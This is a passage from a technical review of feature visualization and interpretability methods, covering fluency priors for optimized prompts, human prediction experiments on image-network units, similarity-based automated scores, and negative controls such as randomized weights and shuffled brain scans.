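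These shortcuts work on the network, so they are real information about it. They also show that a fluency constraint does not control meaning. Saini and colleagues attached each candidate prompt to a changing batch of questions, so that it had to work in many contexts. This is the closest equivalent of the random shifts and rotations used for images.

Penalizing cross-entropy also favours repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict. Suppose a rare word has a cross-entropy of 9 at its first appearance and 0.5 at each repeat. A prompt that repeats it twelve times then has an average cross-entropy of $(9 + 11 \times 0.5)/12 \approx 1.2$, far below the 3.7 of ordinary text. Graham and colleagues set their lower limit of 3 partly for this reason, and they note that the penalty favours generic sentences too. Ordinary writing contains some unpredictable words, and a penalty that keeps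 pushing cross-entropy down removes them. ADAPT has an option that avoids this by stopping the penalty once cross-entropy falls below a threshold.

Changing the model that supplies the fluency also changes the result. Graham and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini in EPO-Assist, keeping the stories and the network under study the same. The average cross-entropy on the story task fell from 8.5 to 5.4, and the average improvement in the target score fell from 2.2 to 1.7. The smaller model mostly made the text fluent, while GPT-4o stayed closer to the wording EPO had found.

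### When the model judges its own prompts

In most of the image experiments, the prior came from outside the network: a blur, a table of average magnitudes, or a separate generator. Thompson and colleagues let Pythia-12B judge its own prompts. With $s_M$ for the activation and $p_M$ for the prompt's probability in the same model $M$, the search maximizes

$$s_M(x) + \frac{\lambda}{n} \log p_M(x)$$

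The prior is circular because its standard for what counts as natural comes from the network the researcher is trying to understand, so retraining that network changes both terms.

The circularity is complete in one special case. Suppose the target is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to "dog" after the prompt, and $\lambda$ equals the number of tokens, $n$. The objective is then

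$$\log p_M(\text{dog} \mid x) + \log p_M(x) = \log p_M(x, \text{dog})$$

which is the log-probability of the prompt followed by "dog". The search would return the text ending in "dog" that the model considers most likely, and there would be no boundary between the unit's contribution and the prior's. Thompson and colleagues used a slightly different target and a $\lambda$ of at most 10 for twelve tokens, so the fluent end of the "dog" frontier is not far from this case.

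For a neuron or an SAE latent, the activation and fluency terms are distinct but depend on the same model weights. A phrase may appear in the prompt because it occurred thousands of times in the training data, which is a fact about the model but not about the unit. The model can also give a high fluency score to text that a person would find unnatural. Saini and colleagues found so much incoherent text among their strongest prompts that they stopped interpreting fluency as readability. They instead treat it as a measure of how close a prompt is to the model's training text.

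EPO can score fluency with a separate model, so that the model being studied doesn't score its own prompts, as long as both models divide text into the same tokens. If a phrase appears when Pythia scores fluency and disappears when another model does, it probably came from the patterns Pythia learned about likely text. Two models trained on the same web pages would learn many of the same patterns, though, as image priors do when they are all trained on ImageNet.

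Comparing units under the same fluency constraint can also help identify what comes from the method. The fragment "OPLE" begins one of the prompts for the layer 17 neuron that seemed to respond to television advertising, and also the most activating prompt for an unrelated neuron in layer 2. Like the recurring house-like shape in Stable Diffusion's pictures, the fragment is more likely to come from the method than from either neuron.

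The most direct check is to replace tokens one at a time. Thompson and colleagues tried 32 substitutes at each position and recorded how far the activation fell with the best and worst substitutes. If even the best substitute causes a large drop, the exact token matters. If some substitute leaves the activation unchanged, the original token is not essential, at least while the other tokens stay the same. In the prompts they examined, the layer 2 neuron depended on the last few tokens, while the advertising neuron also depended on words much earlier in the prompt.

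## Whether visualizations help people predict a network's behaviour

Researchers who work on image classifiers use a prediction task to test whether people have learned something true from a visualization. They show people images that represent a unit, then two new photographs, and ask which photograph activates the unit more. Someone who has learned nothing will be right about half the time. Swapping tokens or editing a picture doesn't test what people have learned, because it shows only what the unit responds to.

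*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as a difference:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

The second term is not always 50 percent, and it turns out to matter.

### Synthetic images against photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran this task on channels of Inception V1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). One side of the screen showed nine reference images that strongly activate the channel, and the other showed nine that activate it least. The reference images were either synthetic, made with Olah and colleagues' 2017 method, or photographs from ImageNet. The two test images in the middle were always ImageNet photographs, one from the very top of the channel's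 activation range and one from the very bottom.

Ten people who already knew about such networks did the task for 45 channels. They chose correctly 82 ± 4 percent of the time with synthetic references, 92 ± 2 percent with photographs, and close to chance without references. With photographs, they were also more often very confident in their correct answers and reached them about 3.7 seconds faster than with synthetic references. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that they helped more than the synthetic images.

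In a second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, photographs again helped more than synthetic images. Experts did no better than lay participants. When participants saw only one strongly activating image as a reference, their accuracy was 64 percent with a synthetic image and 73 percent with a photograph. With all eighteen references, accuracy was 91 percent with photographs, almost the same as in the first experiment, but only 72 percent with synthetic images. The photographs' lead is therefore well supported, though its size is less certain.

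### Getting the answer by elimination

Participants can sometimes answer correctly without knowing what the unit responds to. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial where a participant can see that the unit is not about monkeys and answer correctly by ruling out the test photograph with a monkey.

To measure how much this helps, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0 percent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. An earlier study had found ResNet-50 slightly easier to interpret than ViT-B/32, at 83 percent against 80, but subtracting these baselines puts ViT-B/32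 ahead.

Elimination can't fully explain why participants did better with photographs, because they also did better with them when they saw only one strongly activating image and had nothing to eliminate with.

The 2024 experiments also tested a partial remedy by picking the least activating references from the same categories as the most activating ones. With this control, and with photographs as the only references, people scored 76.2 percent on single neurons of ResNet-50 and 85.1 percent on directions found by dictionary learning, a family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. This 8.9-point gap is nearly as large as the one Borowski and colleagues found between synthetic images and photographs.

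### Which part of the picture matters

Defenders of optimization could answer that picking the correct photograph is the wrong test for a method that is supposed to isolate what causes a unit to respond. A photograph of a dog shows the eyes together with the rest of the face, so viewers can't tell from it which of them the unit needs. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the claim that optimization isolates the cause.

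The researchers made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered part of each with a plain square. They put the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and where the activation stayed highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activates the unit more, which they should be able to do if they know what causes the activation. Fifty crowd workers took part in each of five conditions, and two of the researchers did the same trials to estimate the best possible performance.

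| Reference images | Crowd workers | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Some of each | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

By the survey's definition, synthetic images had a usefulness of 7 percentage points here, and photographs were just as useful. Someone who always chose the copy that leaves the main object visible, without looking at any reference images, would be right 63 percent of the time.

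This experiment provides no evidence that optimized images help people find causes better than photographs do, but it doesn't rule out a smaller or more specialized benefit. The square always had the same size and shape, and one that covers a dog's eye may also cover much of its face. Knowing that only the eye matters doesn't help in that case. For most units, accuracy was only slightly above chance whichever reference images people saw, so the task left little room for one kind of image to outperform another.

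### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

Larger networks might be easier to interpret because they have more units, which reduces the need to represent several features with one unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. The networks' training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units.

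A network's size made almost no difference to how accurately people predicted its behaviour. Accuracy with photographs was around 80 percent for every network, and it was lower for two of the newest designs than for GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. People were more accurate with photographs than with synthetic images for every network tested with both. The researchers tested the two vision transformers only with photographs, because there was no generally accepted way to make synthetic images for such networks.

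With synthetic images, people's accuracy declined as the networks became better classifiers. This decline is hard to interpret because researchers had mostly tuned the 2017 method on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of search steps so that the images activated their units about equally strongly across networks, but kept most of the other settings. Fel and colleagues later reported that the method fails on modern networks, so people may have done worse because the prior suited those networks badly. In support of this explanation, synthetic images were significantly more helpful for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which needs less of a prior, than for the ordinary version.

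In the main experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, the test photographs were the most and least activating images in the dataset. When the researchers used slightly less extreme ones, at the 99th percentile of activation, people who had seen photographs as examples became much less accurate, and people who had seen synthetic images did little better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues had proved that a unit's extremes don't determine its behaviour in between, and here people who had seen only the extremes could not predict the behaviour in between well.

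In the 2026 study by Colin and colleagues, participants clicked where they expected a feature to appear in a new photograph, or described the feature in words, instead of choosing between two photographs. The features were SAE latents from six vision transformers. In the clicking task, where chance is 50, participants scored 86 for a network trained on labelled images and between 71 and 80 for four newer general-purpose networks of the same size. The networks' classification accuracy did not predict these scores.

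Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. They were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, the network on which they clicked least accurately. Every participant saw a MACO picture, nine photographs and nine heatmaps together, so the study doesn't isolate the synthetic picture's contribution.

### Replacing the participants with a similarity score

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the original task. They used DreamSim, a measure of how alike two images look, which its developers had fine-tuned on human judgements. Let $\text{sim}(q, E)$ be the average similarity between a test image $q$ and a set of references $E$. The references are the strongly activating set $E^+$ and the weakly activating set $E^-$, and the test images are $q^+$ and $q^-$. For each test image,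 compute how much more it resembles the first set than the second:

$$\Delta(q) = \text{sim}(q, E^+) - \text{sim}(q, E^-)$$

The predicted probability of a correct answer is then $\sigma(\alpha[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)])$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data.

Averaged over each network's units, this score had a correlation of 0.98 with the human results. For individual units the correlation was 0.80, about as high as the noise in the human data allows. With synthetic references, the correlation across networks was 0.95. The score also predicted new results, with people doing much better on the 42 units per network that it rated easiest than on the 42 it rated hardest. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also reports correlations above 0.74 between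 other computed measures and human judgements.

The automated score made it possible to compare 835 networks, and better classifiers tended to score lower. An untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour.

The formula only measures whether a test photograph looks more like one set of references than the other. It reproduced how well people do without any hypothesis about the unit, so the prediction task may largely measure visual resemblance.

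A general photographic look can't explain a high score on its own, because it adds about the same amount to both similarities and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Content that accompanies the feature can still raise the score. If the strongly activating photographs show birds on branches and the others don't, a branch in the test photograph raises the score just as a bird does.

### Predicting well from a wrong explanation

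The linear example from earlier shows how far this can go. The unit responded only to birds, and birds and branches had a correlation of 0.8 in natural images. Suppose someone sees the reference images and concludes, wrongly, that the unit responds to branches. Faced with two random photographs, this person picks the one with more branch. For Gaussian features with correlation $\rho$, the choice is correct with probability

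$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

which is about 80 percent for $\rho = 0.8$. If one photograph is two standard deviations above average in its amount of bird and the other is two below, the person is right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Even at a correlation of 0.4, extreme photographs like these bring the accuracy to 89 percent.

A person with an entirely wrong explanation of a unit can thus match the scores in these experiments, especially on extreme test images. A natural prior makes this easier because it gives the reference images the same accompanying content as the test photographs. High accuracy shows that a visualization helps people predict the unit's response to that kind of photograph, but not that the visualization is faithful.

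*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, treats being useful to people and accurately reflecting the model as separate requirements for an explanation. A visualization may still be faithful if people can't use it to predict the network's behaviour. For example, a synthetic image may correctly show a fine texture that people can't recognize in a photograph.

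Covering parts of the photograph separates the two better. Someone who thinks the unit responds to branches would wrongly expect the activation to survive when the square hides the bird. In that experiment, the photographs' ten-point lead disappeared among the crowd workers. This fits the idea that the lead came from accompanying content, but the two researchers still did slightly better with photographs, and the low scores overall make the comparison weak. Ratings of how clear a picture looks, such as those that Zhou and colleagues collected for EnergyDPS and Görgün and colleagues for VITAL, can't separate the two at all, because raters make no prediction about the unit that could turn out to be wrong.

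### Inputs outside the dataset

The test images were photographs, which may have given photographs an unfair advantage as references. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want explanations of how a network behaves on natural inputs. They add that optimization is supposed to benefit from being free to leave the range of natural images, because this lets it show more precisely what a unit responds to. If so, synthetic images should have helped with photographs too, but they helped less than the reference photographs did.

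This is a good answer for someone who wants to know how a classifier will treat ordinary photographs, but a weaker one for someone worried about unusual inputs. Optimization can find inputs that the dataset doesn't contain, such as the "ie for example" prompts for the Pythia-12B neuron. All the test images in these experiments were dataset photographs, sometimes with a square on top, so the experiments provide no evidence for or against this benefit.

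A fair test would keep the two kinds of references but use other kinds of test images, such as drawings, edited photographs with the bird removed, or images optimized under a different prior. Synthetic references might then help people more than photographs do, or they might be just as hard to use as before. A newer method could also change the result, since Borowski, Zimmermann and their colleagues used only the 2017 method or close variants of it in their direct comparisons with photographs.

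### People and optimized text

The main papers on optimized prompts don't report a comparable experiment, though one may exist elsewhere. In Cardoso and colleagues' study and in *ContextBench*, raters scored the texts but did not predict activations. Zimmermann and colleagues mention language models as a direction for future work.

Other human and automated studies of language models come close to testing this. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic compared neurons with dictionary directions, but only one author rated them, using texts from across each unit's activation range. The same year, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write descriptions of neurons and scored each description by how well it predicted activations on new text. This task tests prediction, but it uses descriptions rather than optimized prompts.

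The image experiment would be easy to adapt to text. Participants would see dataset excerpts, fluent optimized prompts or unconstrained optimized prompts, and then choose which of two new passages activates the latent more. If the passages came from ordinary web pages, the fluency constraint could raise accuracy for the same reason that photographs did, because fluent prompts would tend to include words that usually accompany the feature. The test should therefore include passages that contain only the feature or only those words, such as an advertisement that never mentions television and a list of television networks that advertises nothing.

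## Control comparisons: internal processing and runs without the network's signal

People can predict a unit's response to photographs fairly well even when they are wrong about what it detects, so researchers have also devised checks that don't depend on human guesses. They can compare how the network internally processes synthetic and real inputs. They can also rerun a method without the network's signal to see what the prior produces alone.

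### Whether a synthetic image takes the usual route

Two images can get the same high "cat" score for different reasons. One may contain paws and whiskers, which units in the middle layers detect and pass on. The other may contain a pattern that raises the score through units that cat photographs hardly activate. This second image would be a poor guide to how the network recognizes cats.

Geirhos and colleagues checked for this in Inception-V1. They used class scores, because everyone knows what a class score is supposed to respond to, and proceeded as follows:

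1. Pick ten ImageNet classes at random and make ten visualizations of each class score with the 2017 method.
2. Collect photographs of the same classes, leaving out any that the network misclassifies.
3. Run all the images through the network and record the activations at each of its 138 layers and sublayers.
4. At each layer, compute the rank correlation between the activations for pairs of images. This is 1 if both images put the activations in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.
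5. Average the correlations for two photographs of the same class ($r_{\text{same}}$), two photographs of different classes ($r_{\text{diff}}$), and a photograph and a visualization of the same class ($r_{\text{vis}}$).

Comparing every pair of photographs in ImageNet's validation set would have taken about 1,800 years, so they used only a sample of pairs. They then rescaled the result for each layer:

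$$\frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

A value of 1 means that a cat visualization resembles a cat photograph as much as another cat photograph does, and a value of 0 means that it resembles it no more than an aeroplane photograph does. The values were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern, and Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images.

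The earliest layers are weaker evidence for this than they appear to be. They respond to edges and colours, and two photographs of cats are barely more alike in those features than a photograph of a cat and one of an aeroplane. The gap between $r_{\text{same}}$ and $r_{\text{diff}}$, which is the denominator, is therefore small. With made-up values of 0.22 for $r_{\text{same}}$ and 0.20 for $r_{\text{diff}}$, a visualization at 0.21 would score 0.5 and one at 0.19 would score −0.5. Geirhos and colleagues dropped the few layers where the gap was below 0.01, and they agree that a visualization may differ from photographs in its low-level features. They base their case on the middle layers, which Olah and colleagues had described as responding to object parts, and many of those layers also had low values.

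Two images could also have a low correlation even if they raise the cat score through the same few hundred units. The measure counts every activation in a layer equally, and the largest layer has 802,816 of them, so the correlation would be low if the images differed in all the other units. A better test would be to switch off the units that cat photographs depend on and measure how far the visualization's score falls.

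A reviewer asked whether the visualizations fail only because they are unlike anything in the training data. Geirhos and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with two other sets of photographs: ImageNet-V2, which contains newer photographs of the same classes, and NINCO, which contains only things that belong to no ImageNet class. In both sets, photographs of the same class were still much more alike than visualizations and photographs were, except in the last few layers. Unfamiliar subjects alone therefore don't explain the result. But both sets have the colours and frequencies of photographs, so the comparison doesn't rule out the unnatural pixels of the visualizations as the cause. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the shift from photographs to visualizations may be larger than the shift to NINCO. If so, a prior that imitates photographs better should increase the similarity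 between visualizations and photographs.

### Starting from a real photograph

Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Accentuation*, got much higher similarity by starting the search from a photograph $x_0$ instead of from noise. Their method exaggerates whatever in the photograph activates the unit. It looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,[\, s(x) - \lambda \,\| h_\ell(x) - h_\ell(x_0) \| \,]$$

where $h_\ell(x)$ contains the network's activations at layer $\ell$, usually an early one. The penalty is small as long as the network still responds to the new image much as it did to the photograph. At every step, the program applies the same random crops to both images before comparing them.

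To test the internal processing, Hamblin and colleagues took 1,751 photographs from 50 classes that Inception-V1 classified correctly, and accentuated each one by pushing it further towards its own class for 100 steps. They then correlated the activations for each new image with those for the other photographs of the class, leaving out the photograph it came from. The ordinary visualizations again correlated poorly. The accentuated images, which they call "super-natural", correlated more strongly with photographs of the class than those photographs did with one another. Without the penalty, the images drifted towards ordinary visualizations. With a very strong penalty, the similarity to photographs was excellent in early layers but worse in later ones.

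The method makes much of this success likely, because each search begins with a photograph of the right class and the penalty favors activations close to that photograph's. An image can also become more typical of the class than a real photograph just by losing some of its individual detail. Suppose each photograph's activations are the class average plus individual detail that is unrelated from one photograph to the next. If two photographs then have a correlation of $\rho$, the class average has a correlation of $\sqrt{\rho}$ with each of them, which is 0.5 when $\rho = 0.25$.

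Hamblin and colleagues also give an example of how such images can mislead. When they accentuated a photograph of an iguana towards the classes it activated least, school-bus-like features appeared. The network had not detected these features in the original photograph, but a viewer might easily conclude that it had. They therefore add a mask that shows the changes only in regions that already mattered to the unit in the original photograph.

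Hamblin and colleagues showed participants an image crop that activates a hidden unit for an unusual reason, and asked which of two similar crops also activates it. Participants were right 58.4 percent of the time with an accentuated image, 55.9 percent with the unit's top dataset example and 50.3 percent with no explanation. Hamblin and colleagues report that accentuation did significantly better, but their standard errors are about 5 points, twice its 2.5-point lead over dataset examples. The task was clearly very hard, and any benefit from accentuation is small.

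Passing the processing check is weak evidence that a picture is faithful. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a realistic picture of cows on grass would pass even if the unit responds only to grass. An ordinary photograph of the class passes with a value of about 1 without any optimization. The stronger the naturalness prior, the easier it is to pass. VITAL, which matches the network's responses to those for real images, should do well largely by design. A failure is more informative for someone interested in ordinary photographs. It matters less to someone worried about strange inputs, since an input that activates the unit by an unusual route still activates it.

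### What language models do with unnatural prompts

Most similar comparisons for text use prompts that make a model give a certain output, rather than prompts that activate a hidden unit. But the search methods are closely related to GCG and EPO, and they produce similar gibberish.

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, asked two small language models to complete facts, such as which continent an island belongs to. They compared prompts written by people, such as "belongs to the continent of", with prompts found by an automatic search, such as "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough". The machine-made prompts worked better. On the larger model, OPT-1.3b, they gave the right answer 46.1 percent of the time and the human prompts 28.8 percent, even though the machine-made prompts had a perplexity of about 30,000 and the human ones about 400.

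Kervadec and colleagues then measured how much different prompts for the same task activate the same neurons, on a scale from 0 to 100. The overlap was 33 to 66 for prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 for prompts of different kinds, including a third kind made of free vectors instead of tokens. A simple classifier could identify a prompt's kind from the activations at any layer. The neurons most typical of human prompts responded to ordinary words, while those typical of machine-made prompts responded more to fragments of code and odd symbols. This last finding rests on very few neurons, only four per model for the machine-made prompts that consist of real tokens.

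The overlap figures resemble the result for images, but part of the gap may come from the wording. The human prompts for a task are near-paraphrases, so they share words, which activate the same neurons. To judge whether 13 to 26 is low, it would help to know the overlap between human prompts for unrelated tasks, which would correspond to the cat and the aeroplane in the image comparison. The overlap between kinds of prompt also tended to be higher in the larger model. Both models are tiny by current standards, so the difference may be smaller in current models.

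A later study by some of the same researchers, *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024), suggests that machine-made prompts are less strange than they seemed. The researchers took sentences from Wikipedia and searched for ten-token prompts that Pythia-6.9B continues exactly as it continues the original text. They collected 208 such pairs and edited both members of each pair.

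In 73 percent of the machine-made prompts, at least one token could be deleted without changing the continuation. The shortened prompts lost an average of 2.6 of their ten tokens. The search has to fill a fixed number of positions, so some of the tokens are probably padding. The last token could almost never be deleted, and it usually led into the continuation as it would in normal writing. For example, the prompt that produced "attack the body's own tissues" contains "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ends with "they". Some of the remaining tokens had hundreds of possible replacements, while others had only a few, which were often related in meaning. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one prompt changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada".

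The results for natural prompts were similar. Nearly all of them still worked after some tokens were deleted, and on average 61 percent of their tokens could be removed. They were about four times as long, which makes deletion easier, but 95 percent had removable tokens even among the last ten. Neither kind of prompt worked after its tokens were shuffled.

If a model ignores much of a normal sentence, a fluency constraint on prompts probably also adds words that the model ignores, and a reader can't tell which ones they are. Deleting tokens one at a time would reveal some of them. This test differs slightly from the substitutions that Thompson and colleagues made, because a filler token may still be necessary even if many other tokens could take its place.

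Melamed and McCabe (2023) found in *Prompts have evil twins* that machine-made prompts also work on models other than the ones used to find them. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They had GPT-3.5 write short texts about things that don't exist, so that no model could answer questions about them from memory. They then searched for unreadable versions from which two small models could recover the originals, and gave these versions to five other models. They also included a good control, the original words in random order with junk symbols inserted, which was the starting point of their search.

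| Text given to the five other models | Correct answers about invented things | Correct answers to simple arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Unreadable version found by the search | 80% | 54% |
| Shuffled words with junk inserted | 54% | 27% |

The control rules out the simplest explanation, that models just pick out the keywords. What the search added also worked on other models, so it didn't only exploit peculiarities of the two models. For feature visualization, this means gibberish in an optimized prompt is not necessarily noise. However, none of these studies compares prompts for the same hidden unit at different levels of fluency, so they don't show whether a fluency constraint makes the internal processing more natural.

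### Randomizing the weights

A negative control removes the network's real signal and keeps everything else. The best-known example comes from saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the pixels that matter to a network's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer. The heatmaps should have changed, because the network now computed something else. With several popular methods they hardly changed, which meant that those heatmaps mostly reflected the photograph.

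Hamblin and colleagues ran this test on feature accentuation, using one photograph of a junco, a small bird, and the four classes that it activates most. As they randomized more layers, the changes to the photograph stopped resembling the target birds and looked arbitrary. With still more random layers, the photograph stopped changing at all because the penalty outweighed the activation. The method passed, but the test was small. They also kept the penalty at the same strength, so the unchanged photographs don't show what the method would draw for a random network under a weaker penalty. This test seems to be the nearest published equivalent for feature visualization.

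As a control for text, Kervadec and colleagues report in a footnote that they ran the same prompt searches on three copies of OPT-1.3b with random weights. The prompts made of real tokens got 0 percent of the facts right in nearly all cases. Effective gibberish therefore depends on what the model learned in training as well as on the search.

The same control would give a different result for a hidden unit. A random network has no facts to retrieve, but its hidden units still have inputs that activate them strongly, and a search will find some. The comparison then depends on whether those inputs look meaningful.

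In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family, on copies of those models with random weights, and on trained models that received fresh random noise in place of each token. A language model described each latent from its dataset examples, then used the description to predict which tokens in other texts activate the latent. The predictions were often about as good for models with random weights as for trained models, but were close to chance when the input was noise. The gap between trained and random models narrowed as model size increased.

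Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure may come from the text. Suppose that each token's vector is a combination of a few features out of many, $x = Dz$, where $z$ is mostly zeros and the columns of $D$ are the feature directions. A random layer multiplies $x$ by a random matrix $W$, giving $Wx = (WD)z$. This changes the feature directions but not $z$, so an SAE can still find the same sparse features. Heap and colleagues also found some evidence in toy models that random networks can make activations sparser.

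Trained and random models did differ when Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. In trained models, this spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models it stayed low, because the latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

If a researcher ran EPO on a random model's latent that responds only to the token "dog", the result would presumably be a prompt that repeats "dog" many times. That prompt would be legible, and also faithful, since the latent does respond to that token. A random-weight control therefore tests whether a visualization shows something the network learned, not whether it is faithful, and legibility alone doesn't establish either. The untrained ResNet-50 that scored above chance on Zimmermann and colleagues' automated measure hints that the same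 is true in vision.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the SAE without changing the language model. They kept the direction each latent adds to the reconstruction fixed at its random starting value in one version, and the weights that determine when a latent is active in another. In a third, they let the directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on standard tests: 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's output.

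Training could still change the directions substantially in the limited version, which matched full training on interpretability. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, so up to 36 percent of its squared length could come from training. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that leaves plenty of room to learn. Still, the results are a problem for anyone who picks SAE latents as targets because they score well on interpretability. A clear visualization of such a latent could accurately show a direction that the model makes no particular use of.

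### Pictures from shuffled brain scans

The most striking negative control comes from neuroscience. Several groups have used brain scans to reconstruct what a person was looking at. In their software, a translator turns the brain activity into features that an image generator takes as input, and the generator turns those features into a picture. The generator plays the same role as a learned prior in feature visualization.

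In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) examined two methods that use text-guided diffusion models to reconstruct images from brain activity. Both methods produced realistic pictures on the dataset their developers had used. On a second dataset, designed so that its training and test images did not overlap, the pictures were still realistic but much less accurate. When people had looked at plain geometric shapes, the methods produced realistic pictures that looked little like the shapes. An older, simpler method without a text-guided generator did well on both datasets.

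Shirakawa and colleagues then shuffled the values at each point in the brain separately across the test scans, so that a scan contained no information about which image the person had seen. One of the two methods still gave convincing results. Its developers had generated five pictures for each scan and shown the one most similar to the image the person had seen, and Shirakawa and colleagues did the same with the shuffled scans. If a random picture has a 20 percent chance of resembling that image, the best of five will resemble it 67 percent of the time. The other method's developers had not selected pictures in this way.

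Choosing which run to keep can also affect feature visualization, depending on the criterion. Keeping the run with the highest activation uses information from the network, while keeping the one that looks clearest or best matches the dataset examples allows the researcher's expectations to influence the result.

*Phantom Evidence* (2026) uses brain reconstruction to explain why a realistic picture is such weak evidence. Let $T$ mean that the picture really carries information from the brain activity, and $C$ that it passes some test. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

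$$\frac{\Pr(C \mid T)}{\Pr(C \mid \neg T)}$$

If the test is whether the picture looks real, a good generator produces a passing image whether or not $T$ holds, so the ratio is close to 1. If the test is to identify the right image among 100 candidates, a genuine reconstruction might succeed about 90 percent of the time and a spurious one 1 percent, so the ratio is 90. But the candidates have to be hard to tell apart. If only one of them is an animal, the reconstruction can pass even when the scan conveyed only "animal" and the generator supplied the other details.

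In *Seeing Without Seeing*, Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) propose a measure based on this idea for pictures of things people only imagine. It combines several existing controls that remove the brain signal, and it includes a comparison within the same category so that a scan that conveys only the category gets no credit for details. A high similarity score with a value near zero on this measure would indicate that the picture came from the generator. They haven't validated the measure yet. They also list ten things that such studies should report, and none of the ten studies they checked reported all of them in a form that others could verify.

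### Translating activations into text

Instead of searching for an input, some newer tools pass a model's activations to a second language model, which describes in words what they contain. The second model is a very strong prior because its output is always fluent and it contains a great deal of knowledge about the world. If the activations come from a sentence about Paris and the description mentions France, the first model may have been representing France, or the second model may have added it.

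The natural control is to withhold the activations from the translator, the second model that describes them in words. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li et al., 2025) found that such descriptions could succeed on existing benchmarks without any access to the first model's internals. In further experiments, the descriptions often reflected the translator's knowledge rather than the first model's. The usual benchmarks therefore can't show whether activations help a translator, because the input text is already enough to answer the questions.

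The tools are nonetheless in practical use. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* of December 2026, Jack Lindsey describes translating internal activity into text as a tractable problem, unlike giving a complete account of a model's mechanisms. Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

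The advantage of an optimized input over a translated activation or a reconstructed brain image is that the researcher can put it back into the network and measure the activation. This check quickly detects images that are entirely invented, such as DEXTER's image for the wing-like feature, which barely activated that feature. It doesn't detect the invented branch behind the bird, because the picture as a whole activates the unit strongly.

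### Controls that feature visualization still lacks

An obvious control would be to run the prior without the unit. In the tilted distribution of Zhou and colleagues, this means setting $\beta$ to zero and drawing ordinary samples from the image generator. Anything equally common in images generated with and without the unit would then come from the prior.

Comparing a unit's samples with those from a prior-only run doesn't fully separate what the unit responds to from what the prior adds. Suppose that 10 percent of natural images contain grass, that 80 percent of images with cows do, and that a unit responds only to cows. Grass will appear in about 80 percent of samples generated with the unit's signal and 10 percent of those generated without it, which would wrongly suggest that the unit responds to grass. The prior-only run shows what the prior adds to images in general, but not what it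 adds to images of cows. Isolating that requires a control within the category, as in the measure that Zhang and colleagues propose. Here, that would mean comparing the unit's activations on many images of cows, some with grass and some without.

Visualizing many unrelated units with the same prior and the same random seeds would identify the content that the method adds regardless of the unit. Researchers noticed the house-like shape in Stable Diffusion's pictures and the fragment "OPLE" in Pythia's prompts this way, but only incidentally. Doing this systematically would take little extra work, since most studies already visualize dozens of units.

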